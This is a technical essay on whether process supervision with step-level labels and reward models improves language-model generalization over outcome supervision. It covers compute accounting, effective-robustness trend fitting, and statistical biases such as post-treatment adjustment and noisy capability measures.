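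| Labelling method | Time | Generated tokens | Average ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, eight continuations | 100% | 100% | 27.7 |
| Probability of right and wrong answers | 16% | 2% | 34.6 |
| Monte Carlo for the first step, probabilities for the rest | 30% | 18% | 36.8 |

Here too, the saving depends on whether it is measured in time or in generated tokens, because reading takes time but generates no tokens. The improvement in quality may partly reflect a weak baseline, since Math-Shepherd, an earlier PRM with Monte Carlo labels, scored 31.5 on the same test. Lee, Hong and Lee used their PRMs only to choose among finished solutions, so the results don't show whether labels that take less compute to produce would also work as rewards in training.

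### Who pays for the labels?

A researcher can count the compute used to produce step labels as part of the process-supervised run or leave it out. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that this choice can reverse the result. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH problems, either with final-answer rewards alone or with an added Monte Carlo reward for steps. To compute the step reward, they cut each rollout into six segments, sampled four continuations from each of the five cuts, and credited each segment with the change in the success rate.

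If the segments are equally long, the text after each of the five cuts adds up to 2.5 full solutions. Generating four continuations from each cut therefore takes ten times as many tokens as the rollout, or ten elevenths of the total, which agrees with the 91 per cent that Singh and colleagues measured. For the same number of generated tokens, the model trained with final-answer rewards received 584 updates and the one trained with step rewards received 50.

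| What is equal | Accuracy with step rewards, compared with final-answer rewards |
|---|---|
| Updates | 1.5 points higher |
| Training time | 7.8 points lower |
| Generated tokens | 14.3 points lower |

The step reward made each update slightly more useful, but final-answer rewards allowed nearly twelve times as many updates for the same tokens. The step-reward model's deficit is smaller at equal time because continuations are quick to generate in large batches and the policy doesn't learn from them. Using one continuation per cut instead of four reduced the deficit to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal time.

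Part of the deficit came from a tight length limit, which cut off 73 per cent of the untrained model's solutions. The model had to learn to finish within the limit, and more updates gave it more opportunity to do so. When Singh and colleagues roughly doubled the limit and gave both methods the same training time, the version with four continuations was 3.3 points behind and the version with one was 1.1 points behind, with a 95 per cent interval for the latter from 2.8 points behind to 0.5 ahead. A step reward that takes little compute may therefore do as well as outcome supervision at equal training time, but none of the variants they tested was clearly better. They used models of up to 4 billion parameters and didn't test the policies trained with step rewards on a different kind of problem.

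*Reward Granularity in RLVR* trains a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K and compares a process reward with an outcome reward. The process reward is given for each step that matches a calculation in the dataset's human-written solutions. Checking for a match takes almost no compute, and the comparison doesn't count the effort of writing the solutions. With equal updates and equal rollouts, the model reached 63.7 per cent accuracy with the process reward and 53.8 per cent with the outcome reward. The gap is about five standard errors, not counting variation between training runs.

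Even in this comparison, equal rollouts didn't mean equal compute, because the process-trained model wrote longer solutions. On a sample of 45 questions, it used 6.5 more steps than the reference solutions on average, while the outcome-trained model used 3.6 more. The extra text is unlikely to explain ten points. The process-trained model's solutions were also less often logically well formed (22 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the outcome-trained model), though that difference is uncertain with only 45 questions.

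Counting the labels toward the budget suits a developer who has to produce them and wants the best model for the whole budget. Leaving them out suits a developer who already has a suitable PRM, or a researcher who wants to know what step feedback adds to training once it is available. The safety claim doesn't depend on how much of the budget the labels use. If a process-supervised model is less capable only because labelling used up its budget, its worse results on unfamiliar problems are not evidence against human endorsement of steps.

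Many cases lie between the two, because one set of labels can serve several runs. Suppose a developer uses a 3-billion-parameter model to label 80,000 solutions, at 36,000 tokens each. This takes about 19 times the compute of one training run in the earlier example. Labeling then accounts for most of the compute if only one run uses the labels, but adds about a fifth to each run's compute if 100 runs share them.

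Reuse has limits, however. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) notes that Monte Carlo labels are highly sensitive to the policy that writes the continuations. A stronger policy may succeed from a step where a weak one usually fails, so labels can become outdated as training improves the policy, and the developer may have to spend compute on labelling again. PRIME, a method described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), avoids separate labelling by deriving step rewards from outcome labels and continually updating the reward model on the policy's own rollouts. This moves the compute into the training run.

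### Search at test time

A developer also spends compute each time the finished model answers a question. In the earlier example, sampling 32 solutions and scoring them with the PRM would take 640 trillion operations. After about 1,400 questions, this search would have used as much compute as the whole training run. Scoring takes a lot of compute here because the PRM is larger than the policy. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025), which uses a different pair of models, scoring 32 solutions took only 2.0 per cent of the compute used to sample them.

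For best-of-N selection, an ORM and a PRM of the same size use about the same compute, because each can score a solution in one pass. The comparison by Lightman and colleagues was therefore roughly equal in test-time compute. But a PRM can also guide the search while the policy is still generating a solution. The PRM scores several possible next steps, and the policy continues only from the best.

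*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that frequent checks aren't always worth the compute they use. Suppose a search keeps four partial solutions and tries four continuations of each. If it checks every step, it writes 48 steps and makes 48 checks to advance all four by three steps. If it checks only every third step, each partial solution grows by two steps without branching, then branches into four, so the search writes 24 steps and makes 16 checks. It can use the saved compute to search more widely.

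With a strong 7-billion-parameter policy, using the PRM to check every third step reached about 88 per cent on MATH-500, while checking every step needed roughly four times the compute to reach 87.5 per cent. A weaker policy that wasn't specialized in mathematics did best on the same problems when the PRM checked every step. How much step scores help at equal compute therefore depends on how often the policy goes wrong without them.

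All these searches used PRMs, so the results show how to use a PRM efficiently but not whether step labels are better than outcome labels. Testing that would require giving both systems the same compute for each question. The outcome-supervised system could use it to sample more solutions and choose among them with an ORM or a majority vote. If that system gave only one answer while the process-supervised system searched dozens of candidates with a PRM, the latter's advantage on unfamiliar problems could come entirely from the extra attempts.

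## Can statistics adjust for unequal capability?

Training two models with equal data or compute usually leaves one more capable than the other, and matching models by capability discards every model without a close counterpart. Statistical adjustment keeps all the models. A researcher estimates the typical out-of-distribution accuracy for a given in-distribution accuracy, then checks whether process-supervised models exceed it.

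### Distance from a trend

Effective robustness, a common adjustment of this kind, comes from research on image recognition. It takes four steps:

1. Choose a set of baseline models and test each one on familiar and unfamiliar problems.
2. Convert every accuracy x, written as a fraction, to its logit, ln(x / (1 − x)).
3. Fit a straight line to the converted scores: logit(out-of-distribution accuracy) = w × logit(in-distribution accuracy) + b.
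4. Use the line to predict the out-of-distribution accuracy of the model in question, convert the prediction back to a percentage, and subtract it from the model's actual accuracy.

The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. Going from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.4 to the logit, while going from 89 to 99 per cent adds 2.5. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, found that a straight line fits best after converting to logits.

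In the earlier example, the process-supervised model scores 90 per cent on familiar problems and 60 on unfamiliar ones, and the outcome-supervised model scores 70 and 55. If the fitted line has w = 0.5 and b = −0.57, it predicts scores of 63 and 46 per cent on the unfamiliar problems. The process-supervised model is three points below its prediction and the outcome-supervised model is almost nine above, although the process-supervised model solves more of the unfamiliar problems.

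The result also depends on which baseline models the line is fitted to. If they are all outcome-supervised, a process-supervised model's distance from the line estimates the difference between the methods at that accuracy. If they include both kinds, the line falls between the two and the difference looks smaller.

Few image models are far from the line, and in one evaluation of 204 models, only a handful had any effective robustness. But Andreassen and colleagues tested pretrained models after every pass of fine-tuning and found that many were well above the line midway through. This advantage then shrank and often vanished by the end, even as accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar images rose. Models trained from random starting weights never had much of an advantage. A process-supervised model stopped early to match a finished outcome-supervised one could therefore look robust only because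 its training is incomplete.

The peak was higher when the pretraining data were larger and more varied, and when the fine-tuning examples were harder. A developer can choose the pretraining data and the difficulty of the examples separately from the type of supervision, so a model's position above the line is not in itself evidence that step labels help.

### Models with different training data

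Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of in-distribution test can reverse the result. They compared models trained on ImageNet, a set of labelled images, with models trained on YFCC, a set of captioned images. The YFCC models appeared more robust when transfer accuracy was plotted against accuracy on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models mostly appeared more robust when it was plotted against accuracy on a test set made from YFCC. A model tends to do worse on a test that doesn't match its training data, so predicting its transfer score from that test gives too low a figure and makes its actual score look impressive.

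Their remedy is to use one in-distribution test for each set of training data. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two tests, the predicted out-of-distribution accuracy is the one whose logit equals

w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b.

This replaces the line with a plane. Shi and colleagues tried it on 148 image models trained on ImageNet, the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, or a mixture of the two. On one transfer test, the ImageNet models averaged 3.9 points above the line fitted using a single in-distribution test, but only 0.6 points above the plane. The typical prediction error fell from 2.2 points to 1.0.

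The same problem could affect the large reward models of Lightman and colleagues, because they trained their ORM on uniformly sampled solutions and their PRM mostly on convincing wrong ones. In their MATH test, a reward model chooses among uniformly sampled solutions, which are closer to the ORM's training data. The test may therefore understate how well the PRM performs on data like its own training data and exaggerate the PRM's effective robustness. A second test could measure how well each reward model recognizes convincing wrong solutions to MATH problems.

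However, adjusting for two scores can remove too much. If step labels make models especially good at the second test, a model's two scores may nearly reveal how it was trained, and fitting the plane can then attribute the supervision's effect to the scores. Shi and colleagues included models trained on mixtures of the datasets so that the fit would not favour models trained on either one. The equivalent here would be reward models trained on some solutions with step labels and others with outcome labels. Fitting a good plane also takes many models, and each additional kind of training data requires more models.

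### Do reasoning models follow a trend?

Effective robustness is useful only if in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy reasonably well. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 image networks and tested them on 172 pairs of familiar (in-distribution) and unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) datasets. Only some pairs showed a clear linear relationship between the two accuracies. On others, models with nearly equal accuracy on familiar images differed widely on unfamiliar ones, all models failed on the unfamiliar images, or the two accuracies were hardly related. Higher accuracy on familiar images never systematically went with lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

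For language models, the trend can depend on the training method. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested over 350 models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and on 15 other question sets. Fine-tuned models of different sizes and designs followed one trend, while models prompted with a few examples or none followed a higher one. The best fine-tuned model was more than ten points ahead of the best prompted model on SQuAD but about level with it on the other sets. A direct effect of process supervision would similarly put process-supervised models on a higher trend than outcome-supervised ones.

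Studies of reasoning from 2025 and 2026 test the trend only indirectly. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) evaluates over 20 open-weight models that are good at mathematics and finds that those trained with RL do much better on other subjects than those trained with SFT. A controlled experiment on one base model gave the same result. These results suggest at least two trends, one for each training method.

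But the trend for SFT may depend on the training data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, removed the hardest examples from the SFT data. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SFT then scored 2.6 points higher than RL on unfamiliar tasks, whereas ordinary SFT had scored lower than RL. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* also proves that, in a simplified setting, SFT transfers when the new problems need solution methods that were common enough in the training data. Two SFT models could therefore be equally accurate on familiar problems but transfer very differently because their training data covered different methods.

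Sometimes there is no trend to fit. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), two language models reached perfect accuracy on problems that needed two reasoning steps, as in their training, and failed almost completely on problems that needed a different number. The logit of 100 per cent is infinite, so such models can't be placed on the plot. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), small changes to MATH problems lowered most models' accuracy only slightly, while harder changes lowered every model's accuracy significantly. A trend fitted to one kind of change may therefore predict the effect of another poorly.

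Leaked test problems can also distort the plot. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* reports that many models that do well on standard benchmarks score close to zero on natural variations of one simple problem, perhaps because their training data included the benchmarks. If so, a model's in-distribution score is too high, and the line predicts too high a score out of distribution. Comparing models that share the same pretraining reduces this problem, because the leak should affect process-supervised and outcome-supervised models about equally.

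Researchers may be able to check for a linear trend even without answers to the unfamiliar problems. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) uses the share of problems on which two models give the same answer. When accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar problems follow a line, these agreement rates follow a line with the same slope and intercept. A researcher could therefore look for a trend in legal reasoning, for example, without paying lawyers to grade the models' conclusions.

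### The 2023 results with a trend

Lightman and colleagues published three pairs of scores for their large-scale comparison, too few to establish a trend but enough to show how the calculation works and how fragile it is.

| Method | MATH, choosing from 1,860 solutions | AP and AMC questions, choosing from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| ORM | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| PRM | 78.2% | 72.9% |

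After the logit conversion, the line through the results for majority voting and the ORM has w ≈ 0.78 and b ≈ −0.19. The PRM scored 78.2 per cent on MATH, for which the line predicts 69.3 per cent on the new questions. The PRM scored 3.6 points higher than that. With 234 questions, the standard error of its score is 2.9 points, so a gap this size could easily arise by chance even if the line were exactly right.

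The line is far from certain, though, because any two points fit a line perfectly and so can't show whether a trend exists. The ORM's score on the new questions also has a standard error of 3.1 points, or about seven questions. If that score had been one standard error higher, the line would have predicted 78 per cent for the PRM, five points above its actual score; if it had been one standard error lower, the line would have predicted 59 per cent, 14 points below.

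Fitting the exams separately gives absurd results. On the three AP exams together, the ORM did worse than majority voting, so the line slopes downwards and predicts 56 per cent for the PRM, 28 points below its actual score of 84. On the AMC questions, the ORM did much better than majority voting, so the line is steep and predicts 82 per cent for the PRM, 29 points above its actual score of 53.

The different numbers of solutions matter here too. With only 100 to choose from, the PRM's lead on MATH would have been smaller. The line might then have predicted a lower score on the new questions, and the PRM would have exceeded that prediction by more. Majority voting is also a doubtful baseline, because it uses no reward model and so has no supervision of its own. A proper line would need many ORMs of different capability, all tested on both sets of problems.

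### Formal effects

Even a well-fitted trend estimates the direct effect only under certain assumptions. Let S be 1 for process supervision and 0 for outcome supervision, C the model's capability, and Y its out-of-distribution accuracy. Y(1) is the accuracy that a training run would produce with process supervision, and Y(0) the accuracy that the same run would produce with outcome supervision. Averaging over runs, which E stands for, gives

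total effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

A researcher sees each run's result under only one of the two types of supervision. But if the researcher assigns runs to the types at random, the groups are alike on average, and the difference between their mean accuracies estimates the total effect of supervision type.

For the direct effect, let Y(s, c) be the accuracy that a run would produce if its supervision were of type s and its capability were set to c. The controlled direct effect is

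CDE(c) = E[Y(1, c) − Y(0, c)].

The direct effect of step labels can vary with a model's capability. They might help weak models to transfer and do nothing for strong ones, in which case a single figure for the effect would be misleading.

Another difficulty is that a developer cannot set capability to c directly, as they could a learning rate. Different ways of raising an outcome-supervised model from 75 to 80 per cent on familiar problems may affect transfer differently, so Y(0, 80) has no definite value until the researcher specifies how the model reaches 80.

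Capability is a mediator of the effect of supervision on generalization, so adjusting for it removes part of the total effect and can also give a wrong estimate of the direct effect. Awadalla and colleagues call in-distribution performance a confounder, and Shi and colleagues write of its "confounding effect". That description is reasonable when the question is whether a model is unusually robust for its accuracy.

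### A false penalty

Suppose capability and transfer follow two equations:

C = aS + U

Y = bC + dS + gU

Process supervision adds *a* points of capability, and *U* stands for everything else that makes some runs more capable than others, such as a better starting model. Each point of capability adds *b* points of out-of-distribution accuracy. Process supervision also has a direct effect, *d*, on that accuracy. The last term allows *U* to affect accuracy directly too, by *g* points for each point of capability it adds. The total effect of process supervision is *ab* + *d*.

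A researcher can measure Y, C and S but not U, and so regresses Y on C and S, which means finding the weights for C and S that best predict Y. The first equation gives U = C − aS, and putting this into the second gives

Y = (b + g)C + (d − ga)S.

The regression therefore estimates the effect of supervision as d − ga. If a = 5, g = 0.4 and d = 0, process supervision appears to lower the score by 2 points even though it has no direct effect.

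Suppose an ordinary run scores 75 per cent on familiar problems with outcome supervision and 80 per cent with process supervision. An outcome-supervised run that also scores 80 must have had some other advantage that added five points, perhaps pretraining on more varied text. If that advantage also adds 0.4 points on unfamiliar problems for every point it adds on familiar ones, it gives the outcome-supervised run 2 extra points there, and the process-supervised run has nothing to offset them. Matching the runs on capability therefore penalises process supervision by 2 points.

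Statisticians call this post-treatment bias because it comes from adjusting for something the treatment, here the type of supervision, has changed. Random assignment doesn't prevent it. It makes U equal on average across the full groups, but matching runs on capability compares ordinary process-supervised runs with outcome-supervised runs that had unusually favorable values of U.

The bias can also favour process supervision. If the outcome-supervised runs caught up through heavy practice on the familiar kinds of problem, the extra capability may transfer poorly, which would make g negative. With g = −0.4, the same calculation attributes a gain of 2 points to step labels even though they have no direct effect.

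In these equations, C and S together determine U, so no regression can separate b from g, even with more data of the same kind. A researcher could separate them by varying capability through something that affects transfer only through capability, but few changes to training clearly meet that condition. Otherwise, the researcher can report how the conclusion depends on g. With an estimate of −2 and a = 5, the direct effect is −2 points if g is 0, zero if g is 0.4, and 2 points if g is 0.8. A claim about direct effects should hold for every value of g that seems plausible.

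### A false benefit from a noisy score

The opposite error arises when the researcher has only a noisy measure of capability. Reliability is the share of the variation in measured scores, among models with the same supervision, that comes from real differences in capability. Suppose the reliability is 0.6, a = 5, b = 0.8, d = 0 and g = 0. Process supervision then raises transfer by 5 × 0.8 = 4 points, all through capability.

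Noise makes the score a weaker predictor of transfer. Within each group, an extra point on the test goes with only 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 extra points of transfer, because part of that point is noise. Multiplying this slope by the five-point difference between the groups, the regression attributes 2.4 points of transfer to capability and the other 1.6 to the type of supervision. Step labels therefore appear to help even when their true direct effect is zero. This is the same regression to the mean that makes two runs with equal scores differ in true capability.

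When both problems are present, the estimate is d + ab(1 − r) − gar, where r is the reliability. With g = 0.4 and the other values as before, the estimate is 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4 points. This is close to the true value of zero only because the two errors nearly cancel, so a small estimate doesn't prove that the adjustment worked.

Reliability depends on the models as well as the test. Suppose the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points. Across very different models whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the test's reliability is 100/109, or 0.92. Across repeated runs of one model whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, it is only 4/13, or 0.31. Using similar runs therefore makes this bias worse, although it makes the comparison cleaner in other ways.

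Researchers can estimate reliability by giving each model two sets of similar problems and correlating the scores within each group. Dividing the measured slope by the reliability corrects the error. In the example, 0.48 / 0.6 gives the true slope of 0.8, and the false benefit disappears. The correction works only for errors that differ between the two sets, such as luck with particular problems. If both sets use the same wording or answer format, a model that handles it badly will lose points on both, and researchers will mistake this for low capability.

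The wording of questions can substantially affect a model's measured capability. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to measure capability, tests seven language models on eight benchmarks with 20 variations of each question. On one benchmark, a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters scored higher than the 4-billion-parameter version on the original questions, but lower when scores were averaged over the variations. A researcher who adjusted for the original score would have treated the larger model as less capable.

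An average score may also be a poor measure of capability, however precisely it is estimated. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes specialist models that had nearly identical average scores across five levels of difficulty but differed widely at the hardest levels. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) finds that accuracy after SFT is often a poor predictor of accuracy after subsequent RL. The model's loss on held-out reasoning examples and the share of problems it solved at least once in many attempts were better predictors. That study tested mathematics and did not examine transfer, but it suggests trying more than one measure of capability before trusting an adjustment.

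*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) is more systematic. It assumes that a few underlying abilities, such as mathematical reasoning and instruction following, determine a model's scores on many benchmarks, and it estimates those abilities and their uncertainty. Adjusting for them would reduce the noise from any single test. The researcher would have to leave the transfer test out of the estimate, because otherwise the adjustment would remove part of the difference the researcher wants to measure. Better measurement would not remove the false penalty, which arises even when capability is known exactly.

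### When the groups don't overlap

Adjustment also requires models of both kinds at similar levels of capability. If step labels help so much that every process-supervised model scores higher than every outcome-supervised one, a regression still produces an estimate, but only by extending the trend beyond the data.

For example, suppose the weakest outcome-supervised model scores 60 per cent on familiar problems and 40 per cent on unfamiliar ones, and the strongest scores 75 and 52. A process-supervised model scores 88 and 65. Extending a straight line through the outcome-supervised models' raw percentages predicts 62.4 per cent for it on unfamiliar problems, so it appears to do 2.6 points better than expected. Using logits instead predicts 67.0 per cent, so it appears to do 2 points worse. Both lines fit the outcome-supervised models equally well, and we can't tell which is right at 88 per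 cent because no outcome-supervised model scores near that level.

The large reward models from 2023 have this problem, because the only PRM scored well above the only ORM on MATH. The small-scale series are more promising because each includes reward models trained on different amounts of data, so an ORM trained on many solutions may score as well as a PRM trained on few. However, Lightman and colleagues tested none of the small models on the AP or AMC questions.

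The usual response is to compare models only in the capability range that both groups reach. This avoids extrapolating the trend, but it limits the comparison to the weaker process-supervised runs and the stronger outcome-supervised ones. These runs are also the most likely to differ in U, so restricting the range may not reduce the false penalty.

### Errors on problems that only one model solves

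Trace error also has a selection problem, because it counts only solutions to problems the model solved, and the type of supervision affects which problems those are. On a test of 60 easy and 40 hard problems, for example, a process-supervised model and an outcome-supervised model might solve different mixes of easy and hard problems, so their trace errors would not be directly comparable.

| Model | Easy problems | Hard problems | Trace error |
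|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-supervised | 60 solved, 3 with a wrong step | none solved | 3 of 60, or 5% |
| Process-supervised | 60 solved, 3 with a wrong step | 30 solved, 6 with a wrong step | 9 of 90, or 10% |

The process-supervised model has twice the trace error, but it reasons just as soundly on the problems both models solve. It looks worse because it also solves hard problems, where flawed solutions are more common. A less capable process-supervised model could look better because it solves fewer hard problems. The comparison can mislead even when the two models are equally accurate, since they may still solve different problems.

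Principal stratification, a method that the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced in 2002, avoids such comparisons. In medicine, it applies to questions such as whether a drug improves patients' quality of life when it also affects who survives. Quality of life is undefined for patients who die, so the comparison includes only those who would survive with or without the drug. Here, it would include only problems that a model would solve whether it was trained with process or outcome supervision. Trace error can't be compared on problems that the model would solve under only one of them.

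A researcher can give both models the same problems, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug. In the example, doing this identifies the 60 easy problems and shows that the models have equal trace error on them. A single attempt per problem isn't enough, because if each model solves a problem half the time, whether that problem enters the comparison depends on chance. Sampling many solutions per problem lets the researcher choose problems that both models solve reliably.

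If the two models answered different random samples of problems, the researcher needs an additional assumption. A common one is monotonicity, meaning here that process supervision never makes a model fail a problem it would have solved with outcome supervision. With solution rates of 60 and 90 per cent, two thirds of the problems that the process-supervised model solves then belong to the group that both would solve. Nobody knows which ones, so that group could contain none of its nine flawed solutions or all of them. Its trace error there is between 0 and 15 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the outcome-supervised model, so the effect is anywhere from a 5-point reduction to a 10-point increase. (These limits also ignore sampling error.)

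Monotonicity rarely holds exactly for language models. In the earlier comparison of SFT on diverse and similar solutions, the much stronger model still missed 53 problems that the weaker one solved. The common group also leaves out the hardest problems, where correct answers most often come with bad reasoning. To include them, a researcher can instead report the share of all problems that a model solves with no wrong step. In the example, this share is 81 per cent for the process-supervised model and 57 per cent for the other. This measure needs no special assumption, but it combines soundness with capability and so estimates a total effect.

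Researchers could also apply principal stratification to capability, by comparing transfer only among training runs that would become equally capable under either type of supervision. In these runs, a difference in transfer can't be explained by an effect of supervision on capability, and the comparison doesn't require imagining an intervention that sets capability directly. But a researcher can't observe how capable a finished run would have become under the other type of supervision, so identifying these runs requires assumptions about how the two capabilities are related. In the equations above, there are no such runs, because process supervision adds five points of capability to every run.

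## Which remaining differences belong to the type of supervision?

Suppose a process-supervised model and an outcome-supervised model were trained with equal data and compute and are equally accurate on familiar problems, but the process-supervised model scores five points higher on unfamiliar ones. The difference in labels could explain the gap. It could also arise because the models were trained on solutions by different writers, learned different methods of solving problems, or format their answers differently.

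If a rival explanation points to a difference that a developer could create without changing the type of label, an experiment should hold that factor equal during training. Adjusting for it statistically afterwards risks the same bias as adjusting for capability, because training has already changed it.

### Who wrote the training solutions

Chen and colleagues found that models forget less when they learn from their own recent answers than from another model's. To find out why, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) trained dozens of language models with SFT or RL on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods reached similar accuracy on the new task, SFT had usually damaged the model's other abilities more than RL had.

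The amount of forgetting followed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the base model and the trained one. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For one problem it is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) × ln(π₀(y) / π(y)),

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the base and trained models give answer y. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged it over problems from the new task.

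They could study this most closely in a small experiment where a network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the base network answers 4 60 per cent of the time, 8 20 per cent of the time, and an odd digit 20 per cent of the time. RL that rewards only evenness tends towards answering 4 in 75 per cent of cases and 8 in 25 per cent. SFT on labels that always give 8 is just as accurate but changes the network much more. If we swap the two distributions in the formula to simplify the arithmetic, the divergence is ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22 for RL and ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61 for SFT.

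In this experiment, a curve based on KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had trained the network. The swapped version explained 93 per cent. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71 per cent.

The training algorithm seems to matter little. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model with SFT on the correct labels closest to the base model's own answers, it forgot less than with RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model gave about the same balance of learning and forgetting as RL. They also tested whether RL forgets less because it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. A version of RL that used only the model's own correct answers behaved like ordinary RL, while a method that learned from other models' right and wrong answers behaved like SFT.

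These experiments used no step labels and measured forgetting, not transfer, but they suggest a control. The same policy should generate the candidate solutions for both types of supervision, and the labels should determine only which solutions are reinforced.

Even then, one model may move further from the base model than the other. When the best of N samples is chosen, the KL divergence of the selected samples' distribution from the base model's is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N. When Uesato and colleagues trained a policy against an ORM, they chose one whole solution from 96, which gives a limit of about 3.6. Against a PRM, they chose one candidate from 96 at every step, so the limit for a six-step solution is about 21. Choosing from four candidates per step would reduce it to about 3.8. Developers choose the number of candidates, so a gap between the models that disappears after this change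 isn't due to the type of supervision.

### Solution strategies and varied answers

Two models can be equally accurate on familiar problems but know different ways of solving them. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a 14-billion-parameter model before and after RL on mathematics. For each of 240 questions, they sampled 16 solutions from each version and had a language model group the solutions by main idea. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after.

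However, 12.7 per cent of the solutions after RL used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. RL may not have taught the model these strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

Cheng and colleagues explain such changes with a simplified model that first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. They prove that, under certain assumptions, RL increases the use of all strategies that work on the training problems and keeps the base model's preferences among them. SFT increases the use of only the strategies in its demonstrations.

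Suppose a base model uses algebra 50 per cent of the time, a diagram 10 per cent and trial and error 40 per cent, and that only algebra and diagrams work on the training problems. After RL, the model uses algebra 83 per cent of the time and diagrams 17 per cent. After SFT on demonstrations that all use algebra, it uses only algebra. If a similar new problem requires a diagram, the RL model can solve it in up to 17 per cent of attempts and the SFT model can't solve it at all. If the new problem requires trial and error, neither model can solve it, because both lost that strategy in training.

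The type of supervision could also affect which strategies a model learns. An answer check reinforces any strategy that reaches the right answer in training, including an unsound shortcut, while accurate step labels reinforce only sound ones. Better transfer is due to process supervision if step labels removed shortcuts, but to the demonstrations if those given to the process-supervised model showed more varied strategies. Hou and colleagues' comparison at equal rollouts suggests that the variety of demonstrations could matter, since larger datasets included more of the rarer methods. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could label the same solutions both ways, train a model on each set of labels, and count the strategies each model uses.

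Training can also make a model's answers less varied even when its strategies stay the same. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to analyse data by writing and running code. They trained one version with only an outcome reward and another with a reward that was half outcome and half the average step score from DataPRM, a PRM that can run code to check a step.

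After 200 training steps, the model's entropy had fallen to about 0.12 with the outcome reward but stayed at about 0.18 with the mixed reward. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, and is zero when all the probability is on one token. The share of tasks that the model solved at least once in three attempts rose only with the mixed reward.

Step labels may have kept the answers varied by giving credit for good work in failed attempts, but a simpler explanation is that the mixed reward had more possible values. As in Hou and colleagues' RL, a task contributes nothing to training when all its rollouts get the same reward. With four rollouts per task and a 90 per cent success rate, this happens 66 per cent of the time under the outcome reward. It happens less often under the mixed reward because step scores usually differ between rollouts.

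Even when these differences are tiny, they can have a large effect, because Qiu and colleagues divided them by their standard deviation. Rewards of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98 become about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Even meaningless variation in the step scores would therefore keep changing the policy, which might stop its answers from becoming uniform.

A placebo could test this by shuffling the average step scores among rollouts of the same task that had the same outcome. The rewards would vary as much as before but would no longer depend on the quality of each rollout's steps. If the shuffled scores preserved entropy and transfer as well as the real ones, the information in the step labels wouldn't explain the benefit. Another control would combine outcome supervision with a reward for varied answers. If that closed the gap, process supervision would be just one way to keep answers varied.

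### Label accuracy, format and length

More accurate labels can give one model an advantage that has little to do with how detailed the labels are. To remove this advantage, a researcher can change the outcome labels to "incorrect" for solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Lightman and colleagues did this approximately when they used a PRM to label whole solutions. A researcher can also make the step labels less accurate by adding errors. Together, the two changes show how sensitive the gap between the models is to label accuracy.

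Cleaner training data don't always help noticeably. Qiu and colleagues trained DataPRM on step labels from a language model, which agreed with people on 86 of 100 steps in a spot check. When trained on unfiltered data, DataPRM chose a correct solution from 16 candidates on 40.9 per cent of tasks. With three different filters, it scored between 39.3 and 40.0 per cent. These differences could easily be chance, because the benchmark has 450 tasks and each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The filters also removed training examples, which may have cancelled out a benefit from cleaner labels.

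The format of a model's output can determine whether it learns to judge steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* trains a 4-billion-parameter language model to judge solutions and rewards it only for correctly predicting whether the final answer is right. One version wrote out its reasoning before labelling the steps and the solution, and its score for finding the first error on ProcessBench rose by 13.9 points. Another version wrote only the labels, and its score rose by 0.7 points. Both versions used the same outcome labels, but responses averaged 1,829 tokens in the first and 48 in the second.

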